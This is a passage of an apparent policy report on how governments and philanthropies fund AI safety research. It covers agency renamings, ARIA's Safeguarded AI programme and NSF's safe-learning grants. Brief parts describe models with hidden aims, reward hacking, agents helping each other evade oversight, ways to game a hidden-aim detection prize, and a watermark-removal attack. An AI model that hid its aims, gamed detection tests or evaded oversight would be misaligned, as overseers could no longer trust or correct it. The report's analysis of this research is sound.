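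Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the announcement kept "safety" in the name and gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. This suggests that the final choice of name was partly political. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

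Both views are reasonable, because the centre kept testing models while the official reason for the tests changed. Axios suggested that resources would be a key indicator of the administration's priorities. On that measure, the administration has not abandoned the centre, since it has asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget.

Renaming the centre CAISSI barely changed its mandate. NIST lists the same six duties, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of two references to its Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's work changed in 2026, when it apparently stopped publishing test results on particular models. That didn't require a new mandate, and the reported order to stop came months before the new name.

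### The NIST consortium

The consortium brings outside organisations together to help NIST develop ways to measure AI. Its original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy AI", The National reported, and more than 280 organisations joined. On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that the renamed group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI systems.

The consortium's tasks changed less than its stated purpose. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says much of the earlier work will continue, and NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August. Of the six task groups, the one most clearly relevant to catastrophe covers chemical and biological security, and NIST is restarting it from the old consortium. Another group will work with IARPA on false information, leaks, bad reasoning and attacks so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence,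 which is again the adoption argument. The other four deal with draft standards, risk assessment, evaluation methods and documentation, which could serve either purpose.

Recruitment may change the consortium's work more than the task list does. In October, NIST's list of the expertise it wanted from members included interpretability, security vulnerabilities and economic analysis, but not safety, red-teaming or fairness. If new members are mostly companies that want to sell AI to the government, they will probably bring different problems to work on than a safety laboratory would.

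Outsiders may struggle to notice such a shift. Members can publicly describe their participation only in NIST-approved wording, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI, and NIST asks to clear their opinion articles before publication.

### The "super intelligence" order

President Trump signed the order behind CAISSI's name, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on September 29, 2026. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. AI companies usually reserve the term for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the government's use of it more aspirational than accurate.

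*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term, "super intelligence", as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a program that forecasts electricity demand counts. Existing legal definitions stay as they are for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so the order by itself does not change which projects qualify for money.

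According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced models, a programme for "super intelligence" might have to drop some of its ordinary AI projects.

For now, the order has mostly relabelled existing work. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names, including a multi-agent "AI Expert" for reasoning about what lies underground. The change also takes up staff time. NASA officials pushed employees to update communications and digital systems faster, according to internal documents and recordings described in *'We are getting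 a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026).

The main danger for research funding is confusion. Before the order, a grant for "superintelligence safety" would almost certainly have been for work on systems more capable than people. In a federal document, the phrase could now refer to work on a chatbot that answers tax questions. NIST says its consortium will build "a measurement science for super intelligence", which means measuring AI in general, though it sounds like preparation for systems more capable than people.

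Records will also be harder to compare. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep saying "artificial intelligence", except for models close to real superintelligence. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. An analyst who searched federal awards for "AI" could find a sharp fall after September 2026 even if spending had stayed the same. Searching for both terms would fix the count but would not show which awards concern dangerous systems.

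### The case for broad definitions

Broad labels also have advantages. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that defining AI safety narrowly, in terms of human extinction, can exclude researchers who have other reasons for working on it, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They expect a broader definition to bring in more supporters and funding.

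Their evidence is a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others from the reference lists of influential papers. They kept those that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motivation, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group concerned problems with noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing on corrupted images. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, and included work on systems that resist correction and theoretical work on extinction.

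The review is good evidence that many people who work on ordinary faults regard their work as safety research, but weaker evidence about the balance of the field. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. The review also mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and its search ended in November 2023. It selected papers by their stated motivation, which does not show whether researchers chose a problem because of its danger or added a sentence about safety afterwards.

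The same result helps explain why funding drifts between aims. If noise and outliers are the most common subject in the field, an open call for "AI safety" will probably attract many proposals about them. That suits a funder who wants such research, but one who is worried about systems that resist correction would have to ask specifically for research on that problem.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a philosophical case for a broad definition of the field. They would count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. They argue that the definition matters because it affects which research people take seriously and who advises governments. They want funders and policymakers to judge each effort on its merits, without first ruling out present harms or future ones.

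This is a sound principle, but it would require a panel to weigh a likely improvement for thousands of people against a small reduction in the chance of a disaster. A broad label lets the panel avoid that comparison and fund whatever is easiest to score. The definition does still exclude projects whose only aim is to increase sales of AI, but many official uses of "trustworthy AI" are looser than that.

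A broad label may also help a programme survive a change of government. The American testing centre outlived the administration that created it, partly by presenting its work as standards, security and innovation. That is only one case, and its supporters in Congress and industry may have mattered more than how it described its work.

The argument that broad labels attract new researchers is less convincing. The Alignment Project had a narrow purpose, yet it drew hundreds of applications and brought in specialists from other fields. Clear problems and adequate funding seem to have been enough to attract them.

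### Telling useful breadth from drift

A broad programme is useful when its funder has decided which aims it covers and can show what each received. The European AI Office's tender, for example, covered topics from discrimination to chemical weapons, but the office set aside a sum for loss of control before anyone bid, so that money could not go to a proposal on discrimination, however strong. AI Forge has no such published division, and its council could fund any mixture of its challenges.

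Funders can also check whether a grant changes what a team does. They could ask applicants what they would work on without the money, and compare each applicant's proposal with their recent papers. This would help distinguish a robustness researcher who is moving into a new field, such as testing monitors against deceptive agents, from one who has relabeled last year's project with a new introduction.

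Some projects serve several aims, so any division of funding by aim will be partly arbitrary. An agency could split a project's budget between two aims, for example 70% to reliability and 30% to catastrophic risk. Reviewers would disagree about the shares, but each dollar would appear only once in the total.

Setting shares in advance could lose the programme the votes it needs, because supporters who agree on "AI safety" may disagree when they have to choose between funding work on dialect bias and work on hidden aims. If that is a risk, a legislature could approve the broad label and require the agency to report each award's main purpose afterwards, with independent readers checking the classifications. GAO's staff did such a check on 119 nanotechnology projects, about twice as many as the Alignment Project has funded.

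## ARPA programmes, prizes and focused research organisations

A funder can also limit drift by changing how it pays for research. An ordinary grant leaves researchers a lot of freedom to interpret the aim. Other mechanisms shift that freedom, and often the risk of failure, to someone else.

### Five ways to pay for research

ARPA programmes take their name from DARPA's original title, the Advanced Research Projects Agency. In each programme, one director chooses a technical goal, hires teams to work on parts of it, and moves or stops their funding as results come in. A focused research organisation is a temporary team that produces one tool or dataset, usually one too big for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. With shared computing, the funder gives researchers time on its computers.

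| Mechanism | Who sets the problem | Who bears the risk of failure | How the funder judges progress | How easily the aim can shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Mostly the researchers, within a call | The funder | Reports and papers | Easily, if the call is broad |
| ARPA programme | One director | The funder, and teams whose work the director stops | Milestones, demonstrations and the director's judgement | Quickly, if the director changes course |
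| Prize | The sponsor | The entrants | A published test | Hardly at all once the rules are out, but the test may miss the aim |
| Focused research organisation | The founders and the funder | The funder | Whether the tool exists and people use it | Slowly, because the team has one product |
| Shared computing | The users | The funder, though users risk their own time | Mostly the amount of use | Very easily, unless the funder reserves time for one subject |

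Real programmes often mix these. AI Forge, for example, has challenges set by DARPA but a council that picks the projects.

Shared computing gives a funder the least control over what research is done. In September 2026 NSF launched a centre to widen researchers' access to computing power, as Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. A student could use that computing power to look for hidden objectives in a model or to make a shopping assistant faster. A funder that wanted more research on hidden objectives could reserve, say, a fifth of the computing time for it, much as the European AI Office set aside money for work on loss of control.

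### Checking an AI system against a model of the world

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a good case for judging the ARPA approach, because its first director began with an unusual theory and later abandoned part of the plan. The founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), argued that testing gives too little assurance because testers can try only a limited number of prompts. It proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that the system would stay within agreed limits.

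*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper Dalrymple co-wrote, defines the method's three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank with a toxic liquid.

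1. The world model: each minute the pump adds u litres, from 0 to 10, and the factory draws off d litres, from 2 to 6. A tank holding x litres will hold x + u − d a minute later.
2. The specification: x must never exceed 100.
3. The controller: the AI may choose any u while x is 92 or less, but at most 2 when x is higher.
4. The proof: from 92 litres or less, the next level is at most 92 + 10 − 2 = 100. From a level between 92 and 100, it is at most 100 + 2 − 2 = 100. A tank that starts within the limit therefore stays within it.

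The proof takes two lines of arithmetic but covers every possible pattern of demand, for as long as the tank is in use. Nobody needs to know how the AI chooses u. An untrusted AI could write the proof, because a simple, reliable checker would reject a false one. Checking a proof for a real system is much easier than finding one, which may be extremely hard.

Few real systems allow such certainty, so the thesis uses probabilities. Its sample specification requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

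### When the world model is wrong

The main objection is that the real world is hard to model. If a valve jams and the factory draws nothing, the pump can add 10 litres to a tank holding 92, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it relies on the factory always drawing at least 2 litres.

Errors like this could easily outweigh the certified risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a world model leaves out something important and, to be cautious, that any such omission leads to harm. The total risk is then

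0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.01%

That is about 100 times the risk in the certificate. The problem is worse if the AI has aims of its own, since it might look for harmful actions that the model does not describe.

Dalrymple anticipated the objection, and one part of the programme aimed to disprove the claim that nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world. He proposed that teams of people audit the models, that the models allow for a range of possibilities where nobody knows the odds, and that a monitor compare incoming data with the model's assumptions. In the factory, the monitor could stop the pump in time if it measured the flow every second, but if it measured only once a minute, it might not detect the jammed valve until after the spill.

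He also restricted the programme's first applications to areas that scientists already understand well and can measure in detail, and where small initial differences do not make outcomes unpredictable. Electricity grids and supply chains might qualify, but a chatbot that manipulates a lonely person or an AI scientist working on a poorly understood virus probably would not. The approach is therefore most promising for preventing failures of critical systems, and much less promising for controlling an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

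### What ARIA funded and what it cancelled

ARIA gave the programme £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan had three technical areas, which Dalrymple wanted to judge in different ways:

- Scaffolding would produce a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. ARIA would judge its theorists largely by how much they and their colleagues built on one another's work.
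- Machine learning would adapt advanced AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. The applications teams would set its benchmarks.
- Applications would put a safeguarded system to work in a real organisation.

Many of the theory teams came from British universities. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an Oxford group working on formal certification of AI agents and a Birmingham group developing a type of certificate for systems that involve chance. A project on the learning theory of AI safety, led by Vanessa Kosoy, has closed.

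One of the applications teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. Patients would benefit, but the companies would too, so they have good reason to pay for the work themselves. Taken alone, this is mostly a reliability project. Dalrymple argued for such work because he thought nobody would adopt the safer kind of AI unless it also performed well.

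In 2025, ARIA invited bids to run the machine-learning area, with a deadline of October 1 (ARIA, 2025). By November 28 it had cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. He had already thought he would probably choose no winner. When ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping the competition immediately, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision.

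ARIA made this decision on grounds of additionality, ending funding for work that it concluded companies would do without public money. A committee halfway through a normal grant round would have found this much harder. The teams that had prepared bids bore some of the burden.

Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million (31% of the budget) meant for machine learning would go to the tools. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards if the method was ready within 15 years and preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

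ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It now wants some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The new aim is easier to achieve, because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than a hospital or a power market. It also has a precedent in DARPA's HACMS programme, where formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The change mostly avoids the objection about modelling the world, though Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems later.

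The programme began as a way to contain advanced AI and now mainly protects other systems from attack. This differs from the drift in the nanotechnology budget because ARIA announced the change and gave its reasons. The work is still relevant to catastrophic risk because verified software would better resist break-ins by criminals using AI models or by agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, though it would not reveal whether an agent had hidden aims.

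There may also be capability spillover. Dalrymple wants AI companies to train their next models with the free tools, because a proof checker's feedback is much harder to game than a set of test cases. That could reduce reward hacking and would also make the models better at programming and mathematics.

### A prize for finding hidden aims

A prize needs a target that a judge can check. For interpretability, a sponsor might offer $5 million to the first team whose tool correctly classifies at least 95 of 100 secret models as having or lacking a hidden aim.

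To build the test, the organisers make 100 copies of a free model. They train 50 to pursue various hidden aims and train the other 50 briefly on ordinary conversation. An entrant downloads the original model and measures how far each copy's weights have moved from it. If the hidden aims changed the weights by about 1% and the conversation training by about 0.2%, a cut-off of 0.5% would sort all 100 correctly, and the entrant would win without interpreting anything. This method would be useless on a company's new model, because there would be no original without hidden aims to compare it with.

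The sponsor could give the honest copies just as much training and require the tool to name each aim, but the naming requirement could create another loophole. If a prize copied AuditBench's rules, with 14 possible behaviours and ten guesses per model, an entrant who learned the list could name the same ten every time and succeed on about 71% of the models, assuming each behaviour was equally common.

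A better contest would allow one guess, use several unrelated models, and have a rival team create new hidden aims after entrants submit their tools. But it would cost more to run and would still test only planted aims.

Prizes also favour entrants with money. A team with a 10% chance of winning $5 million would lose money on average if its research cost more than $500,000. A large company can take such risks repeatedly, but a university group may not be able to afford even one. Grants for early work would help, though the funder would then bear part of the risk that a prize is supposed to pass on to entrants.

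Security is better suited to a prize because a break-in is easy to recognise and hard to fake. A sponsor could pay anyone who breaks into software that ARIA's teams have verified, including by exploiting something the specification omits.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

All these mechanisms depend on persuading capable people to work on the funder's problem. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money that takes, using data on which scientists applied to which targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These calls cover particular diseases, groups of patients or methods, but the NIH also funds many projects that scientists propose themselves.

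He measured how closely each call's stated objectives matched the wording of a scientist's earlier work. A simple comparison of applications and award sizes would have been misleading, because a generous call also attracts more rivals, which puts some people off. Myers therefore first estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect, and then fitted an equation that his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give in this form:

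chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals + ε

The ratio of σ to φ shows how much money makes up for a loss of similarity. For example, if a less familiar topic lowers the chance of applying by 0.6 percentage points and each extra $1 million raises it by 0.2 points, the funder must add $3 million to keep the scientist equally likely to apply.

Myers found an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10% more money moves scientists only about 1% further from their usual work. In the 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the funds, an extra $1 million a year. This implies a rise from roughly $330,000 to $1.33 million a year. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, compares this small move to switching from a vaccine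 for one virus to one for another, with the same laboratory animal and approach.

A scientist's similarity to a call mattered far more than money. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Targeted calls can still be worth the cost. Myers found that they produced at least as many publications as open funding, and that the higher cost might be more than offset because more productive scientists applied. Accounts differ on how long the effect lasts. Dinerstein's summary of the draft reported that many scientists went back to their old interests when the money ended, but Myers described the changes as persistent in his 2024 slides. The slides deserve more weight because they are later and come from the researcher himself.

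These results help explain why broad calls for proposals drift from their intended subject. If an agency doubles its budget for "trustworthy AI", most of the new applicants will probably already work on something close to that phrase, and few will switch to studying hidden aims for a larger grant. The wording of the call will probably affect who applies more than the size of the grant does.

The Alignment Project attracted specialists from other fields with fairly small grants, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Myers. The British institute had written many of its problems in the language of established subjects such as complexity theory, so some of these specialists had to change their research less than their job titles suggest. Theorists also have no laboratory to rebuild. Myers studied biomedical scientists in the 2000s, and his dollar figures are probably too high for mathematicians,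 though perhaps not for a team that needs to experiment on large models.

A safety funder could therefore gain more by spending a few months restating its problems in terms other fields understand than by raising its maximum award. It could also support doctoral students, who have less existing work to give up. One-year projects like AI Forge's give an established scientist little reason to change direction, because the disruption of switching comes early and the funding soon ends.

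### Larger teams and joint funds

NSF's Tech Labs initiative is intended to give each independent research team $10–50 million a year, according to the Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in how governments fund science. Even the lowest amount would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap, and it is close to CAISSI's whole budget for 2026. The initiative aims to let teams of proven scientists change their ideas without applying for another grant each time.

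That freedom would suit interpretability, where a promising method may fail after a year and the team needs to try another. It also makes the choice of team unusually important, because the initiative is not specific to AI safety and a group funded to study hidden aims could move to a more marketable problem without a new application. NSF could prevent this by agreeing on the main purpose with each team and letting only the methods change.

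Joint calls let smaller funders pool their money. In 2026 Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others backed a $10 million fund for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents. The subject deserves the money, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident did much of their damage by sharing what they had found. But joint funding makes it harder to tell who is responsible for choosing projects. A company that sells agents may want them to cooperate reliably on customers' tasks, while a public body may be more concerned about agents helping each other avoid oversight.

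Focused research organisations would suit a narrower set of safety problems. A good candidate is a large public library of models with known hidden behaviour, for testing detectors and auditing tools. NIST built thousands of such models for TrojAI, but most were too simple to resemble a deceptive agent. A professor would get little academic credit for maintaining the library for five years, and an AI company would have little reason to share it with rivals. The project would also have a clear endpoint. Another possibility is building the shared libraries of tasks that researchers want for uplift studies.

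The format is a poor fit for basic research on how models develop goals, because nobody can say in advance what the work will produce or when. It would also poorly suit an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations, which the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. Companies keep releasing new models, so a clearinghouse that closed after five years would soon be out of date.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes units inside NIH and NSF with the authority to run randomised trials of funding methods. One trial might give some review panels "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer fund a project that the others dislike. Another might compare fast grants with ordinary ones. In AI safety, a golden-ticket trial could show whether panels reject good proposals to study hidden aims in AI systems because the results are hard to measure.

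Safety programmes make few awards, which makes it difficult to compare funding methods. Suppose a funder split 60 grants evenly between two methods, and 6 of the 30 projects in one group produced a tool that other researchers adopted, against 12 of the 30 in the other. The difference would be 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 23 points, so it could be due to chance. A useful trial would need several governments to combine their awards and agree beforehand on what counts as success. Judging success by the number of papers would reward the same easily measured work whose value the trial was meant to test.

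## How much of the money reaches catastrophic-risk problems

The funders described so far do not report how much of their spending goes to catastrophic-risk problems, so any figure is an estimate that depends partly on what happens to the money after an agency awards it.

### Three hypotheses

Most of the money may go to research on reliability and competitiveness. If so, most awards would go to problems that customers would pay to solve, teams would mostly continue their earlier work, and funders would judge success by accuracy or adoption.

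Another possibility is that a substantial part of the money goes directly to catastrophic-risk problems. Hidden aims in AI models, AI help with weapons and loss of control over AI would then appear in award descriptions as well as in calls for proposals. Officials deciding whether to restrict a dangerous model would also use some of the results.

The money could also reach these problems indirectly, through tools, people and methods. A student trained on a self-driving car project might join a team working on AI control, or software written to find rare crashes might help someone find rare misbehaviour in an agent. The awards would look the same if the money had helped only reliability research, and the difference would show only years later. This hypothesis is hard to disprove because supporters can always say the benefits have not arrived yet. To test it fairly, a funder would have to name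 the expected tools or careers in advance and set a date for checking.

All three are probably true to some extent, so the useful question is how much of the money goes each way.

### A simple estimate

The money that reaches the target is

M = B × s × a

where B is the programme's budget, s is the share spent on catastrophic-risk problems, and a is the additionality of that share. It would be a mistake to use the additionality of the whole programme. Companies might have paid for most of its work on coding mistakes and for none of its work on hidden aims, and an average of the two would be wrong for both.

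The table applies the formula to an invented programme.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Relevant share | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Additionality | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Money that reaches the target | $3 million | $12.5 million | $40 million |

The relevant share matters most because it is the more uncertain input. Starting from the low case, raising only the share to its high value gives $15 million, while raising only the additionality gives $8 million. A funder can also change the share more easily, since an agency can reserve money for a subject but cannot control what companies and philanthropists would have done without its funding.

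The formula measures spending, not progress. A good $3 million project could do more to prevent a catastrophe than $40 million spent on a method that turns out not to work.

### A test case from the National Science Foundation

NSF's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is a good test because its call was unusually specific and NSF published a summary of every first-round project. A learning-enabled system, such as a car that uses an AI model to recognise pedestrians, has a part that learned from data. NSF launched the programme in February 2023 with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures.

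NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent. That describes the agent in the coin experiment, which navigated well but to the wrong place. NSF also welcomed ways to inspect a model's internal logic for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. It excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, the kind of relabelling that *Safetywashing* warned about a year later. It also excluded defence against attackers, so work on Trojans or jailbreaks needed other funding.

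Applicants had to state in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and explain how they would check. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections. It offered up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years for projects that included experiments on an actual system.

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on a programme making about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that money was part of the $20 million, taxpayers provided about $15 million.

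### Sorting the first awards

NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. The table uses the same four questions and counting rule as the one for AI Forge. The answers are judgements based on summaries of one or two sentences.

| Project | Would ordinary testing expose the failure? | Does anyone hide it? | Could one occurrence be very large? | Would a customer pay? | Kind of problem |
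|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs (Wisconsin) | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Supervising home robots and self-driving cars (Princeton) | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Protecting power systems in rare events (Virginia Tech, Berkeley) | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error (Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State) | Partly | No | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |
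| Safe learning for robots that rely on vision (Pennsylvania) | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Mathematical assurances for generative AI (Harvard) | Rarely | Possibly | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
| Adapting to unexpected obstacles (Illinois, South Carolina) | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Learning safely in unknown environments (Pennsylvania, Berkeley) | Partly | No | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |
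| Stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia) | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Safety checks for autonomous systems (Nebraska, Augusta) | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Checking the output of generative AI (UCLA, Illinois) | Partly | No | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |

Six projects are mostly about reliability, five are mixed, and none is mostly about catastrophic risk. The answers about size are again the easiest to dispute. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's grantees and other researchers, points out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all make the same mistake. But changing every answer about size to "yes" would only make all 11 projects mixed.

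Harvard's project comes closest to being mostly about catastrophic risk, because it aims to provide assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour in the near or long term. It would count if the team studied models that conceal when they stray.

Some of the researchers' examples are clearly about ordinary driving. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a model trained on driving data that mistakes an unfamiliar object for a billboard with 95% confidence and indicates that the car can safely continue. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* says the Nebraska and Augusta team wants to prevent collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. These are real dangers, but car companies have strong reasons to deal with them.

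### Why a specific call produced ordinary projects

NSF specified the standard of evidence in much more detail than the danger, so a team could satisfy every condition with a delivery robot. The conditions probably even favoured such teams, because "never drives above the speed limit" is much easier to write as a formula than "never deceives its operators". Experiments are also simpler with physical machines. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, plan to test their methods on robotic cars in a miniature city.

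The wording also mattered. "Learning-enabled systems" is an engineering term, and according to *Science of Safe AI*, most of the funded researchers came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machines. This fits Myers's finding that scientists mostly apply to calls close to their existing work.

The projects fit NSF's call, so the result isn't drift on NSF's part. Open Philanthropy has more reason to be disappointed, because it listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. It was able to choose a subject more exactly when it recommended $1 million for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. Their project, which is much closer to the question of hidden aims, studies whether language models form internal representations of their users and of themselves as separate agents.

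### The second round and the papers

The programme's researchers met in Philadelphia in February 2025. ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by grantees from both rounds. None of the titles mentions deception, hidden aims or loss of control, though the talks may have covered more than their titles show. The two closest to alignment are about learning rewards safely under uncertainty and bringing an agent's norms into line with people's. Others concern cars in near-collisions and robots that help older people live at home. Zhang's *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (2025) studies how people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm, much as applicants in Colombia manipulated data to qualify for welfare.

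One talk was about watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text or images as the work of an AI model. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark. The attacker makes small random changes to the output, keeps those that do not lower its quality, and repeats this until the pattern is gone. This attack removed the watermarks of several existing schemes with only a slight loss of quality.

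This result is useful to governments planning to rely on watermarks against fraud or propaganda, but it is only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. It is also doubtful evidence that the programme produced research that would not have happened otherwise. The paper came out in November 2023, less than six months after the first deadline for proposals, so the team had probably done much of the work before any grant money arrived.

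### What the programme's money bought

NSF's summaries do not give the size of each award. If the 11 awards were equal, each was worth about $0.99 million. A sceptic might count only the Harvard project as relevant and assume that half of its work would have happened anyway:

$0.99 million × 0.5 ≈ $0.5 million

Someone more generous might also count half of each of the four other mixed projects, which makes three projects' worth of money, and assume 90% additionality:

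3 × $0.99 million × 0.9 ≈ $2.7 million

So about 5% to 25% of the round reached catastrophic-risk problems directly. The additionality figures are guesses, but no reasonable guess would bring the share near half.

There is some reason to think that much of the publicly funded academic research on AI safety would not happen otherwise. *Science of Safe AI* makes the familiar argument that companies neglect safety because it is hard to make money from. This argument is stronger for generative AI than for cars, because a car crash brings lawsuits, while a company may profit from a generative model long before anyone knows how it could fail.

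Additionality would also rise if science funding became scarcer. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, NSF expects to fund 7% of proposals under the administration's 2027 request, down from 18%. A rejected team would then be less likely to find money elsewhere in the agency. But there would be much less money in total, so this is a poor way to raise additionality.

NSF has since archived the programme, and its page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, gives no reason. The original call covered only two years, so NSF may simply have let the programme end. Participants at the Philadelphia meeting, including researchers on language models and learning theory whom NSF had brought in, set out a newer agenda that included attacks on AI agents, groups of agents that mislead one another, and models that reason at length. A third round could have paid for some of this research.

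### Safety as a share of AI research

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* article by Yoshua Bengio and others, put safety at 1–3% of AI publications. The figure does not separate catastrophic risk from ordinary faults. If, for illustration, a quarter of the safety papers were about catastrophic risk, they would make up 0.25–0.75% of AI publications. A count of papers also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a result that changes how companies test their models.

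A comparable figure for public spending is harder to produce, because budgets rarely separate safety from other AI research. NSF wants $655.2 million for all its AI work in 2027, according to the House committee's summary. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, at $10 million a year, would be about 1.5% of that. It would be a smaller share of what NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025, since the 2027 request is a cut. The 1.5% leaves out NSF's other safety research, which includes part of AI Forge and many ordinary grants. But most of the programme's projects were about reliability, so the figure overstates its contribution to preventing catastrophe.

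### The Genesis Mission, philanthropy and companies

The American government's larger efforts to use AI in research aim to speed that research up. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. According to the House committee, Congress has given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons $115 million to use AI to speed up its work. The combined $265 million is about 13 times the planned budget of NSF's safety programme.

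As with Europe's gigafactories, the comparison shows the government's priorities but not how much safety research it should fund. The mission makes some safety problems more urgent because it involves AI systems that plan and run experiments in government laboratories, the kind DARPA now wants researchers to learn to control. If a fixed share of the mission's budget went to that research, for example 2%, these two sums alone would provide $5.3 million.

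Philanthropists spend more on the narrow problem. Resolution's grant of up to $160 million is eight times the planned budget of NSF's programme, and nearly all of it is for alignment. How much research the grant will add is less certain, because several of Resolution's founders were already doing alignment research for the British government. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* uses the same broad label as European officials, but its aims include overseeing AI systems with superhuman abilities in settings where people cannot check the answers directly. One of its featured projects is about eliciting and testing for deception.

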